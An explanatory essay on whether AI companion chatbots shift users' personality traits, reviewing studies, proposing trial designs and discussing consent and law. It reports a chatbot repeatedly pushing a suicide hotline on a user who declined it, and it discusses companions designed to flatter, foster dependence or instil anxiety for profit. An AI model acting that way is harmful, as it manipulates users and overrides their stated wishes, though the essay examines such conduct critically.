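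Attachment to the AI rose by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second. These percentages make the change sound larger than it was, because a move from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale counts as a 100% rise. On average, participants still disagreed that they felt attached, but 36 of the 89 who had confided in an AI agreed that they did at the end. Dependence on AI, which included losing control over use, changed about equally in both groups.

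The team gave participants no Big Five test, but one weekly questionnaire measured how much they liked spending time with other people, which has a lot in common with extraversion. Scores rose by 5.4% among those who confided in an AI and by 2.2% among the others.

The difference between the groups, which is the relevant test, was not statistically significant (p = 0.126). The margin of error runs from a disadvantage of about 1 percentage point to an advantage of 7. Chandra and colleagues still treat the results as support for the idea that confiding in chatbots may improve social relationships, because the first rise was statistically significant and the second was not. They also point out that two thirds of the people who confided in an AI liked company more at the end, but nearly half would score higher the second time even if nothing had changed.

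Still, the result is a reason to doubt that confiding in an AI for a few weeks makes people less interested in human company. Some participants gave a plausible explanation for the opposite effect. They said they had tried the AI's suggestions for handling a conflict and got on better with people as a result.

### Changes that users describe themselves

Interviews can reveal changes that no questionnaire covers. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 13 people, most of them women, who had AI companions. It also analyses 43 survey responses and nearly 42,000 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. The interviewees' relationships had lasted about ten months on average. None of the interviewees had set out to fall in love with an AI, and several had started by using it for job applications or creative writing.

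One interviewee said a companion had changed their beliefs so much that they left their religion. Another said the relationship had helped them to develop and "to be more social with humans". Three said expressing their emotions to the AI left them better able to support other people. Two said it had helped them recognise that they were neurodivergent (autistic or having ADHD), which is a considerable change in how they see themselves even if their behaviour stayed the same.

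The effects on marriages were mixed. One man said his wife liked how happy the companion made him. Another participant's husband had asked for the AI relationship to end, and the participant had tried to persuade him that it took nothing from their marriage. Lee and colleagues interviewed neither spouse. Spouses have usually known users since before they began using the companion, so interviewing them would be an easy way to get informant reports.

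Some people in the Microsoft study described harm. One talked to Gemini about depression, became frustrated when it kept offering a suicide hotline they had said they didn't need, and ended up feeling worse about themselves. Another found ChatGPT a great comfort after a fight with their partner, and wrote at the end of the study, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night."

Such accounts are good evidence of how users see themselves and what they think helped or hurt them, but weak evidence of what caused a change. The person who left a religion may already have had doubts and taken them to the companion, which helped put them into words. The person might have left anyway, a year later or after talking to a friend. Leaving a religion is also a change of belief, and someone can do it without becoming more open or less agreeable.

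The people who tell these stories are also unusual. Lee and colleagues recruited through online communities for people with AI companions and through TikTok accounts about AI companionship. People who tried a companion, got bored and deleted it would rarely appear there. Six of the 13 interviewees described past trauma, and eight mentioned being neurodivergent without being asked. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), whose participants were recruited from Reddit, acknowledges the same bias towards people already invested in their companions. It also says that its participants' accounts can't settle whether companions improve wellbeing or increase isolation.

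Several of the 13 volunteers Lee and colleagues interviewed said they had become better with other people. Such a sample can't show how common these changes are, so the interviews are more useful for deciding what to measure next. For example, researchers could test this claim by giving the interviewees' friends a questionnaire.

### Whether users are attached or addicted

Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a 12-study review led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. They checked whether the evidence justifies describing companion users as attached or even addicted, as researchers often do. They found that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

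In psychology, attachment means more than fondness or frequent use. It has four parts:

- wanting to stay close to someone
- turning to them for comfort in distress
- using them as a secure base from which to explore the world
- feeling distressed when separated from them

Addiction also requires more than heavy use. An addicted user loses control over the habit, lets it crowd out other things in life, or continues despite real harm. Someone who chats for an hour every night to calm down before bed doesn't meet any of these criteria.

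*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* takes the opposite view and treats companions as attachment figures. It cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used them for emotional or mental health support. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality, which is a sign of distress at separation. Comfort and grief match two of the four parts of attachment. A third part, the secure base, is harder to demonstrate, because researchers would have to show that having the companion makes users more willing to try new things elsewhere.

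The review covered only 12 studies, and its authors had lost the records of their original search. Its conclusion is limited to what those studies measured. It doesn't rule out attachment or addiction, and better studies might find attachment in some users.

Part of what users feel close to may also come from the users themselves. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 companion users talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, the users had begun to see it much as they saw their own companion. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants likewise moved their companion to another company's AI after an update spoiled it. For such users, losing an app may not end the relationship or any influence it has on them.

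A companion can also have a lasting influence without inspiring deep attachment. Most of the 103 users in China reported fairly low closeness, and the researchers concluded that trust and daily habit sustained the relationship. In the toy model, influence depends on the conversations continuing, and a habit could keep them going for years.

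## How a trait change caused by AI could be detected

A trial could show whether AI companions change their users' traits, and researchers have already tried out most of its parts separately.

### A trial with two kinds of companion

Suppose researchers recruit adults who have never had an AI companion but would like to try one. They randomly give a third of them a chatty, outgoing companion, a third a quiet, reserved one, and the rest a diary app that asks every evening how their day went. Everyone fills in Soto and John's questionnaire at the start and every three months. After a year the researchers withdraw all three apps, then measure everyone again three and six months later.

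Comparing the two companion groups shows whether the AI's manner matters. Both groups have the same new routine and similar expectations of it, so a placebo effect should raise their scores about equally. Comparing them with the diary group shows what a companion adds to reflecting on one's day. People in the diary group also age and live through the same events as the others, so background trends can't be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

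The two companions have to stay different for the whole year. In Xing, Niu and Srivastava's simulations, chatbots drifted towards their users' manner, so a reserved companion might turn chatty with a chatty user. The steering vector that Kirk and colleagues used should keep an AI's manner steadier than written instructions would. The researchers should still score a sample of each companion's messages every month to check that the two still differ.

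The recruitment advertisement should describe a study of apps and everyday life without mentioning personality, because Krämer and colleagues found that people who sign up to change themselves improve even on a waitlist. Researchers can mix statements about personality with questions about sleep, money and hobbies. Participants will still know they are being studied. In *Long-term Measurements*, a paper on how to study the lasting effects of chatbots, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn that people may chat differently when they know researchers are logging what they write.

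Before the random assignment, each participant names two or three friends or relatives as informants. The researchers ask these informants what the participant is like, without mentioning AI. Some will hear about the companion anyway, but they won't know which change to look for, whereas many observers in the PEACH trial probably did. The researchers should expect missing ratings, since *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* reports that only 342 of the 552 people who finished PEACH had usable ratings from an observer.

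With permission, participants' phones could also record how many people they call and how many hours a day they spend in conversation. The software would have to exclude speech to the AI companion, or users who talk aloud to it would appear more sociable than they are.

A year is a long time to keep people in a trial, but a shorter trial could miss the effect. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) follows up the Microsoft trial in which 89 people confided in chatbots for five weeks. Dependency had not measurably risen in that time, so the researchers studied a longer period. In the toy model, half-lives of 30 and 90 days give similar totals after a month, but totals of 0.44 and 1.22 after a year.

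Researchers can tell whether a change lasts without the conversations by measuring personality again after participants lose access to the apps. But losing a companion can upset people. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which users felt less loss when they were warned that an AI interaction would end. The researchers should therefore announce the end date at the outset and wait three months before the next questionnaire, so that it doesn't mainly measure grief.

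The trial could then tell apart several results that a single questionnaire would confuse.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| After a year, the chatty companion's users rate themselves as more extraverted than the reserved one's, but informants and phone records show no difference | Self-concept alignment |
| Self-ratings, informants and phone records all differ after a year, but no longer do six months after the apps are gone | The companion kept renewing a state |
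| All three still differ six months after the apps are gone | The companion's manner changed a trait |
| Users of both companions differ from the diary group in the same way on all three measures | Having a companion matters, but its manner doesn't |

### How many people the trial needs

The number of people depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to be able to find:

people per group = 2(1 − ρ²)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

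Here d is the true difference between the two groups' final scores, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between people's first and last scores. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d. A high ρ makes the effect easier to detect because the first score then predicts most of the variation in the last one. With ρ = 0.8 and d = 0.1, the formula gives 2 × 0.36 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 565 people per group.

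| True difference (d) | Per group, ρ = 0.8 | Per group, ρ = 0.7 | To recruit per group if half drop out (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 141 | 200 | 282 |
| 0.1 | 565 | 800 | 1,130 |
| 0.05 | 2,260 | 3,200 | 4,520 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. A trial with three groups would have to recruit about 3,400 people to detect a difference of 0.1, which is roughly the change that occurs over a decade of ageing. This figure assumes that half of them drop out, which is not pessimistic, since nearly two thirds dropped out of both PEACH and Zhang and colleagues' year-long survey.

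Some participants will also not follow their assignment. Suppose a quarter of the companion group stop using their companion within weeks, and 15% of the diary group download one. The groups then differ in companion use by only 60 percentage points, so a true effect of 0.1 would appear as 0.06, and the trial would need about 1,570 people per group to detect it. Excluding these participants from the analysis would be worse, because people who give up on a companion probably differ from people who keep it.

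Dropout can also make a trait appear to change when it hasn't. If sociable people got bored with the reserved companion and left, the remaining participants would be more introverted on average, even though nobody had changed. Paying people to complete the questionnaires whether or not they still use the app would keep more of them in the study.

The researchers should name their main prediction before they begin, for example that the chatty companion raises extraversion. If they tested all five traits separately at the usual 5% significance threshold, they would have roughly a 23% chance of finding at least one apparent effect even if the companions changed none of them.

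### Why one user can't find out

Suppose Tom wonders whether his companion has changed him, and takes the questionnaire today and again a year from now. If the questionnaire's reliability is 0.85, then 15% of the variation in scores is noise, and the change between two scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.15) = 0.55 standard deviations. Only a change of more than 1.96 times that, or about 1.07 standard deviations, clearly exceeds measurement error.

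For extraversion, the threshold is 0.86 points, so Tom would have to raise about ten of his twelve answers by one step. One in forty people whose extraversion had not changed would still appear to rise that much. The threshold is higher for narrower scores. In PEACH, the responsibility facet had a reliability of .63, which puts its threshold at about 1.7 standard deviations.

Tom could fill in the questionnaire on four separate days at the start and four at the end, then average each set. If the errors were independent, this would halve the threshold to 0.54, which is still larger than most effects in this field. In a group of 565 people, the errors largely cancel out and add only about 0.02 standard deviations of uncertainty to the average change. A trial could therefore show that companions raise extraversion by 0.1 on average, even if researchers could not identify any individual whose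 extraversion rose because of them.

Even a very large change wouldn't tell Tom the cause, because he can't see how he would have turned out without the app.

### When the questions change their meaning

Scores from different years are comparable only if the questionnaire still measures the same thing in the same way, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. Using an AI companion could easily violate this condition, because someone who talks to one for an hour every night might start to count those hours when she decides whether she "is talkative". The averages below are invented and cover the four statements that measure sociability, with scores on the negatively worded statements already reversed.

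| Statement | At the start | A year later, case A | A year later, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is outgoing, sociable | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Is talkative | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Tends to be quiet (reversed) | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Is sometimes shy, introverted (reversed) | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The average rises by 0.3 in both cases. A rise in sociability explains all four answers in case A but not in case B, where it should also have made people less shy.

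To test whether the answers to a trait's statements changed together, researchers fit two statistical models. The first lets the average answer to each statement change freely over time, and the second allows only changes that come from the underlying trait. If the second model fits much worse, the answers did not change together. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* applied this test to PEACH, and all three traits failed it among the people who had chosen to change them. Extraversion failed most clearly, because sociability had risen without the rest of the trait.

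The test also supports the suspicion that PEACH changed people in ways they had not asked for. Seven of the nine facets failed the test among people working on a different trait, compared with four among people working on the trait in question. The same test might give an early hint of unrequested change in companion users.

A failed test means that the trait's average score describes the change poorly, not that no real change occurred. For example, people may have become more sociable without becoming more assertive. The test can also miss small or moderate violations. In simulations by the PEACH researchers, their criterion detected 73% of the violations they had built in and wrongly flagged 3% of the cases without one.

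The test cannot detect a shift that moves every answer equally. If a companion keeps telling its user how outgoing she is, she may raise all four ratings by the same amount and pass the test without behaving any differently. The same happens if she starts to judge herself by a new standard. Researchers can check for a changed standard by also having participants rate a few fictional people. If a character who seemed patient in January seems short-tempered in December, the participant's standard has changed.

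Very short questionnaires allow only limited tests of invariance. Carrillo and colleagues checked their measures of trust in AI and enjoyment of thinking for invariance across four weeks, but they report no such check for the Big Five, which they measured with only two statements per trait.

### Learning from people who chose their own companion

Most evidence will probably keep coming from surveys of people who chose to use an AI companion. Surveying the same people repeatedly can still help if the analysis separates differences between people from changes within each person.

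| | Usual hours a week | Usual neuroticism | Neuroticism after a month with three extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 2 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Farah | 12 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

Farah and another user are each slightly calmer after a month of heavier use of their AI companions. Comparing the two still makes companions look harmful, because Farah uses hers more and is more neurotic. She may have been anxious long before she downloaded the app.

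A panel model that respects this distinction gives each person their own usual level and then analyses only the departures from it:

trait departure now = a × trait departure last time + b × use departure last time + noise

The number b shows whether using the app more than usual comes before a change in the trait. A matching equation, in which the trait predicts later use, shows whether the influence runs the other way. Akbulut and colleagues recommend these models, called cross-lagged panel models, for future research. Their own data couldn't show whether feeling closer to the AI led people to disclose more to it or the other way round. The simplest cross-lagged panel models mix the difference between Farah and Jonas with the changes within each of them, so researchers need the version that includes a separate level for each person.

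That version needs at least three surveys, and more are better. Zhang and colleagues had two. They could adjust for a person's earlier wellbeing, but a single earlier score only roughly measures how someone usually feels. Differences between people that the score misses can be mistaken for an effect of the chatbot.

A break-up like Priya's will still bias the model's estimates, because it changes both use and distress within the same person. Surveys four months apart will also miss an effect that takes a week to appear and another week to fade. Someone who has talked to her companion for exactly an hour every evening for three years is the kind of user people worry about most, but her data add almost nothing to the estimated effect of use, because her use doesn't vary from month to month.

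### Reading traits from chats

Users of AI companions write thousands of messages, and a language model could estimate their traits from this text without questionnaires. Evidence on how well this works is mixed.

Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three models transcripts of interviews in which 555 US adults talked about recent experiences. The models' scores correlated only weakly with people's own answers to a ten-statement questionnaire, with a highest correlation of .27. When the researchers ran one model three times on the same interviews, its scores agreed closely. The model was therefore consistent but inaccurate, and its errors differed from person to person.

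*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Seven commercial models scored people's streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-ratings about as well as other people's ratings usually do, or better, and also predicted daily behaviour. Averaging the seven models' scores worked best. The material may explain part of the difference, since a diary kept over many days covers more of a person's life than one interview about a stressful event.

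Training the model also seems to help. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that scores came closer to self-ratings the more researchers had customised the model for the task, and that general-purpose models with no task-specific training did worst. Lubag (2024), in *Understanding ourselves through AI*, describes a study in which a chatbot talked to 1,444 students for 20 to 30 minutes. Its scores were fairly reliable but did not separate some traits well, which would be a problem in a trial that predicts a change in one trait but not in another.

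Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) ran the test closest to everyday AI use, in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* They trained a model to infer personality traits from more than 62,000 real chats by 668 ChatGPT users. The model was right up to 60% of the time, according to *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026). Whether that is much better than chance depends on the number of categories. Random guessing is right half the time with two equally common categories and a third of the time with three.

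Detecting change is harder than telling people apart. If a text score correlates at only .27 with the trait, a true shift of 0.1 moves the text score by about 0.027, and the trial would need some 7,700 people per group instead of 565. Better scoring would lower that number, but it could still confuse a change in personality with a change in how people write to the AI. In Castiello and colleagues' experiments, people wrote more negatively to an anxious AI than to a calm one. If a company made its companion calmer, users' messages would probably sound calmer the same day, and text scores could show a drop in neuroticism that existed only inside the chat. Mitchell and colleagues caution that poorly validated text scores are at best weak approximations tied to one context.

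### When an AI has edited the writing

Researchers could avoid this problem by studying what people write elsewhere, such as emails and posts, but many people now have an AI polish those. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts. In one part of the study, they trained programs to recognise authors' traits from their writing, had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrite the texts, and ran the programs again.

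The programs' average accuracy score for personality (F1, which runs from 0 to 1) fell from .658 to .602. Random guessing would score .514, so the rewriting removed nearly two fifths of their advantage over chance. The content hardly changed, so an author could approve every edit and still sound less like herself.

The errors were also systematic. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the programs more often rated their writers as high in openness and agreeableness and low in extraversion. Suppose a woman starts running her emails through an AI in June. A study that scored her emails all year could conclude that she had become more agreeable and less extraverted, when only her emails had changed. If thousands of people did the same, their writing would grow more alike, and researchers could mistake this for a convergence of personalities. Sourati and colleagues found that in Reddit stories, local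 news and computer science abstracts, the complexity of writing varied less from text to text after ChatGPT's release.

Some clues to personality survive AI rewriting. People high in neuroticism use more negative emotion words, and this link was as strong after rewriting (a correlation of .199) as before (.190). Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, lists the link between pronouns and extraversion among those that the AI weakened. But that correlation was already tiny and only fell from .064 to .055, which took it below the threshold for statistical significance.

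In a study of people who use AI companions, the messages they type to the AI are probably more reliable evidence than their emails, since few people polish a message to a chatbot. Recorded speech would be even more reliable.

### What chat histories give away

Removing names from chat histories does not make them anonymous. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information. The researchers removed messages in which people stated details such as their age or religion, then asked a language model to guess the writers' traits from the rest. It identified country well (an F1 score of .86) and gender fairly well (.76), mostly from the first 5% of a person's history.

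Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It misclassified half of the women as men, partly because it associated technical topics with men, and it failed to identify anyone aged 45 or over. A model that estimates personality may rely on similar shortcuts, so a woman's personality might appear to change when she starts asking programming questions.

Researchers could score the messages on each user's own phone and collect only the scores. The phone could also add random noise to each score before sending it, a technique called local differential privacy. The noise hides any one person's score but averages out over a large group. The technique would suit this research, which can't reveal much about individuals anyway, but it would require a larger sample.

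### What only the companies could show

Donated chat histories come only from people willing to share them. AI companies have everyone else's, including those of people who lost interest or dropped out of the surveys. They also know which version of a model each user talked to on which day, so whenever they change a model's manner, they create a natural experiment, an event that changes people's circumstances roughly as a researcher might have done.

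The best-known case came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Many users called GPT-5 cold or robotic, and the company temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats the switch as a natural experiment and analyses the first 48 hours of public reaction, which is long enough to measure outrage but too short to detect a change in personality.

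Do and colleagues compiled 30 such changes on 19 platforms from February 2023 to May 2026, including shutdowns and the removal of features, and compared posts in the platforms' Reddit forums before and after. They used other forums as a guide to general trends to estimate how each forum would have continued without the change, and treated the difference between this estimate and what happened as the effect. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts all rose immediately, and most of these rose more when the change disrupted the relationship more.

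This is good evidence that users' states depend on what companies do to their companions. It can't show a change in anyone's traits, because the analysis tracks a forum's average and the people posting may differ from week to week. An upset user posting for the first time can shift the average even if nobody's mood has changed. The researchers also included most kinds of companion updates only if users had visibly objected, so the results provide little evidence about updates that drew no protest, which might include one that made a companion slightly more flattering.

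A company could measure the effect much more precisely than is possible in a university trial by introducing a new manner in stages. Suppose it gives a warmer model to a random half of its users in March and to the rest in September, and invites users from both halves to fill in a personality questionnaire in February and August. If neuroticism fell by 0.03 standard deviations in the first half and rose by 0.01 in the second, the estimated effect would be −0.04 standard deviations. With 20,000 people answering in each half, the margin of error would be about 0.01.

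The questionnaire is essential because logs record how people behave with an AI, not how they treat their families. The update would also have to change only the model's manner. If the new model were warmer, cleverer and better at remembering, researchers couldn't tell which of these changes mattered. Some users of the old version would leave for a rival, so the company would have to keep surveying those who left.

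*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a smaller example of such cooperation, a month-long experiment that researchers ran with OpenAI to see whether daily use changed people's preference for confiding in AI. Adding a personality questionnaire at the start and end of an experiment like this would take each participant about ten minutes.

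## Consent, and what the law requires of companion services

Before an operation, a surgeon has to explain what will happen and what could go wrong, and the patient can refuse. Nobody has a conversation like that before downloading a companion app. No study has yet shown that companions change their users' traits, but if they do, most users will not have agreed to the change.

### Three ways a chatbot could change someone

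Nina, the student in PEACH, chose to become more conscientious. Tom only wanted company, and any change in his extraversion would be a side effect. Now suppose a company discovers that anxious users cancel their subscriptions less often, so it makes its companion sound slightly anxious, and one user, Marta, becomes more neurotic over the next year. Li and colleagues warn of this kind of abuse, in which companies give an AI traits such as submissiveness, anxiety or self-denial to help with advertising, political messaging or customer loyalty.

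| | Nina | Tom | Marta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she or he was told | The trait, the direction and the exercises | Nothing about his traits | Nothing about her traits |
| Who intended the change | Nina and the researchers | Nobody | The company |
| How to reverse it | Stop the exercises, or work towards the opposite goal | Stop the chats, if he notices a change | The same, but the company wants her to stay |

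Even Nina's consent was incomplete, because PEACH participants also seemed to change in ways they hadn't chosen, and the researchers could not have told her about every risk. The review *Ten Concerns About Personality Change Interventions* describes the risks and social effects of such programmes as underexplored. Asselmann and colleagues list potential harm, pressure to conform and wider social disparities among the ethical problems. Nina, for example, might want to be more conscientious only because employers advertise for organised people. Coaching could also widen existing gaps, since the people who finished PEACH were already slightly more conscientious than those who dropped out.

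Tom could probably reverse some of his change by deleting the app, but the consequences of that change may last. If he had left his religion or stopped calling an old friend while using the companion, deleting the app would not undo that.

### Whether Tom's company needs his permission

One view is that Tom has nothing to complain about. Friends, jobs and marriages may change people too, and nobody asks for their formal consent first. Starting a job, for example, seems to raise conscientiousness a little. Some personality changes may also be welcome. Leuenberger points out that an agreeable companion can give users a more confident and positive view of themselves. If companies had to get consent for every possible effect, they would end up warning users about many changes too small for any of them to detect.

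Critics reply that a companion differs from a friend because users may not notice its influence, a company designs it for profit, and millions of people may talk to the same personality.

The point about noticing is the weakest of these. Most people who discussed personal topics with GPT-4o noticed no change in how they saw themselves, but people also copy their friends' manner without noticing. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* defines manipulation as a hidden influence on someone's decisions that infringes their autonomy, and acknowledges that it is not always clearly distinct from persuasion. Marta's company is hiding something from her, while Tom's isn't, because it doesn't know that he has changed. If Tom's company surveyed its users, found that their traits were shifting, and chose not to tell them, his case would look more like Marta's.

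The objection about the company is stronger. Leuenberger argues that both people in a good human relationship have something invested, whereas neither the companion nor its provider returns the user's attachment. Lange (2026) adds that trust cannot be repaired in the usual way, because the user talks to the companion but it is the company that acts. If Tom is picking up a friend's cynicism, he can say so, and the friend may apologise and try to change. An apology from his companion would not commit the company to anything. The companion users Lee and colleagues studied found companies' model updates and new restrictions more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public.

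Employers and advertisers also influence people for money, so the profit motive alone doesn't determine whether a company's influence is acceptable. That also depends on which of the user's wishes the company serves. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. Similarly, Tom may want another hour of chat tonight but also want to be someone who goes out more. A company that measures success in hours of use has a reason to serve only his wish to keep chatting.

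Such a company could also change how Tom sees himself without planning to. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people whose self-ratings moved closer to the AI's also tended to enjoy the conversation more. If this shift makes chats more enjoyable, a company that keeps whichever version users like best may choose the one that most changes how they see themselves. But this is a correlation from one short chat, and the enjoyment may have come first.

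A personality change too small to trouble any one user can still matter when a companion has many users. Suppose a companion with 10 million users raises each user's neuroticism by 0.1 standard deviations, or about one questionnaire answer. If their scores follow a bell curve, the number who score more than two standard deviations above the old average rises from about 228,000 to 287,000. Individual consent can't deal with this problem, because each user could reasonably accept a change that small.

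Users might not all change in the same direction. Knox and colleagues think companions that resemble one another could nudge people towards a common average, while agreeable ones could reinforce each user's eccentricities. They doubt the two effects would cancel out, but there is little evidence about the size of either.

Requiring Tom's permission for every slight drift would be unreasonable, but a company with millions of users has good reason to find out what its product does to them and to tell them. Changing someone on purpose, as Marta's company does, is much harder to defend without asking first.

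### Whether later approval counts

Suppose Tom learns after a year that his companion has made him more outgoing, and he is glad. His approval doesn't settle whether the change was acceptable, because the change itself may have produced it. Beforehand, he might have valued his quiet evenings and objected. In an extreme case, a company could make its users more submissive and then cite their lack of complaints in its defense.

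*Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?* discusses this problem in people who alter their personalities through brain interventions. In its example, a procedure changes a woman called Kelly in ways she did not foresee, and the change leads her to approve of her new self. The paper concludes that her approval can still be autonomous, provided others did not unduly influence her decision to improve herself and the process did not cause a mental disorder.

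This argument works for Nina because she freely decided to work on her personality. If the coaching left her more comfortable with herself as well as more organised, her approval of both changes can count. The argument doesn't settle Tom's case, because he never made such a decision, or Marta's, because the company made it for her.

On a stricter view, some methods are suspect even with consent. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* argues that techniques acting directly on moral emotions bypass reasoning and make the person a "passive recipient", whereas education and cognitive therapy usually require effort. By that standard PEACH is acceptable, because Nina had to do the exercises. Tom's evenings are more doubtful if talking gets easier only because he associates it with feeling good. But a warm friend could have the same effect, and hardly anyone would say that violated Tom's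 autonomy. The objection is stronger when someone chooses the method to avoid the user's judgement.

Tom's approval would be worth more if he gave it after learning how the change happened and spending a few weeks without the companion. It would also help to know what he had wanted before he started using it. Even then, his approval would be a reason for him to keep using the app, but it would not entitle the company to change other users, who might feel differently.

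### Proposed safeguards

Li and colleagues propose that companions should describe their own personality to users, for example by saying that they tend to be optimistic and supportive and that this may influence the user. But such a description may add little, because participants in their study could already tell what GPT-4o was like, and those who discussed personal topics still came to rate themselves as more like it. A more useful notice would tell users how the companion is likely to change them, but writing one would require long-term studies that nobody has done.

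Experiments by Kleinert, Heinrichs and Schiller suggest that reminding users they are talking to an AI might weaken their bond with it somewhat. But Tom already knows his companion is an AI, and he still talks to it every evening.

Li and colleagues also want users to be able to choose or adjust an AI's personality, and Leuenberger similarly proposes adjustable agreeableness. Lee and colleagues found that some users already do this by writing instructions for their companion, although a model update can spoil the result. Choosing a personality gives users more control over the AI's influence but doesn't remove it. A shy user who chose a shy companion would avoid drifting towards a manner unlike their own, but might become even shyer.

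Another suggestion is to ask users at suitable moments whether a conversation has given them a new perspective on themselves. Someone who hasn't noticed a change will say no. The question could also cause a change in self-concept, as prompts to compare oneself did in the experiment Küchler reports.

*Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, based on a survey of 344 Character.AI users, proposes similar prompts along with "dynamic consent scaffolding", which could mean asking users for consent again as the relationship develops. Tom, for example, might be happy to chat about his day in January but have second thoughts by December, when he talks to the companion every night. Neither this paper nor Li and colleagues' tested whether its proposed safeguards work.

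Limits for minors have gone furthest in practice. Li and colleagues think minors are at particular risk because their self-concept is less stable. Knox and colleagues report that Character.AI decided to bar under-18s from open-ended chats. Zhong's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026) found that several companion apps in China now require adults to verify their identity and that some lock minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Yao Rong, an education professor, told Zhong that pop-ups and a youth mode don't prove that a platform has done its duty if its design still encourages dependence. These reports don't show whether the companies' changes affect how teenagers develop.

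### What the laws would catch

None of the three main laws on the subject mentions gradual change in a user's traits. The table shows how they would probably apply to Tom and Marta.

| Law | Tom's unintended drift | Marta's company steering her |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Almost certainly allowed | Banned only if it distorts her behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm |
| California's SB 243 | Allowed | Allowed, if the company follows the rules on notices and self-harm |
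| China's measures on human-like interaction | Allowed, unless the company induces dependence that damages his relationships | Probably banned |

### The European Union's ban on manipulation

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

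Tom's company uses no such technique. Marta's arguably does, and the act's introductory notes help her case because they mention harms that accumulate over time. But she would have to identify a decision, such as renewing her subscription, and show that significant harm was at least likely. She would struggle to show that she had changed at all, because one person's scores are too noisy. The ban also covers harm to groups, but it is unclear whether a regulator could add up thousands of very small changes.

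A neighbouring clause bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This ban also applies only where there is significant harm, but it doesn't require the victim to have made a particular decision. That could make it easier to protect a teenager than an adult like Marta. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

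Other parts of the act might require companies to look for such effects. If regulators classed companions as high-risk, providers would need a risk management system. Knox and colleagues think this classification is uncertain, because the most relevant category, emotion recognition, seems mainly to cover systems that identify people's feelings from their faces or other biometric data.

### California's notices and reminders

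California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking otherwise. They must also have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. When they know that a user is a minor, they must by default send a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that it is time for a break. A teenager who chats for an hour every evening would never chat long enough to get this reminder.

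The law doesn't limit how a companion may influence its users' personalities. An early version of the bill came closer to doing so. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

Marta could try suing under ordinary US liability law instead. Knox and colleagues explain that, to claim for purely emotional harm, she would have to show that the company knowingly disregarded an obvious risk of severe distress and behaved intolerably. Her company acted knowingly, but a slight rise in neuroticism is hardly severe distress.

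### China's limits on psychological control

China's rules come closest to covering Marta's case. Five government agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover AI services that simulate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that work assistants and customer service are exempt if they don't provide such interaction, and that the rules probably don't apply to providers outside China.

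According to the full translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 10 forbids providers from offering a service whose goal is to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. A company that set out to make its users anxious would probably break this rule even if nobody could prove harm. Article 8 bans excessive flattery that induces dependence and damages users' real relationships, and manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their interests. Neither article would apply if Tom simply became more outgoing.

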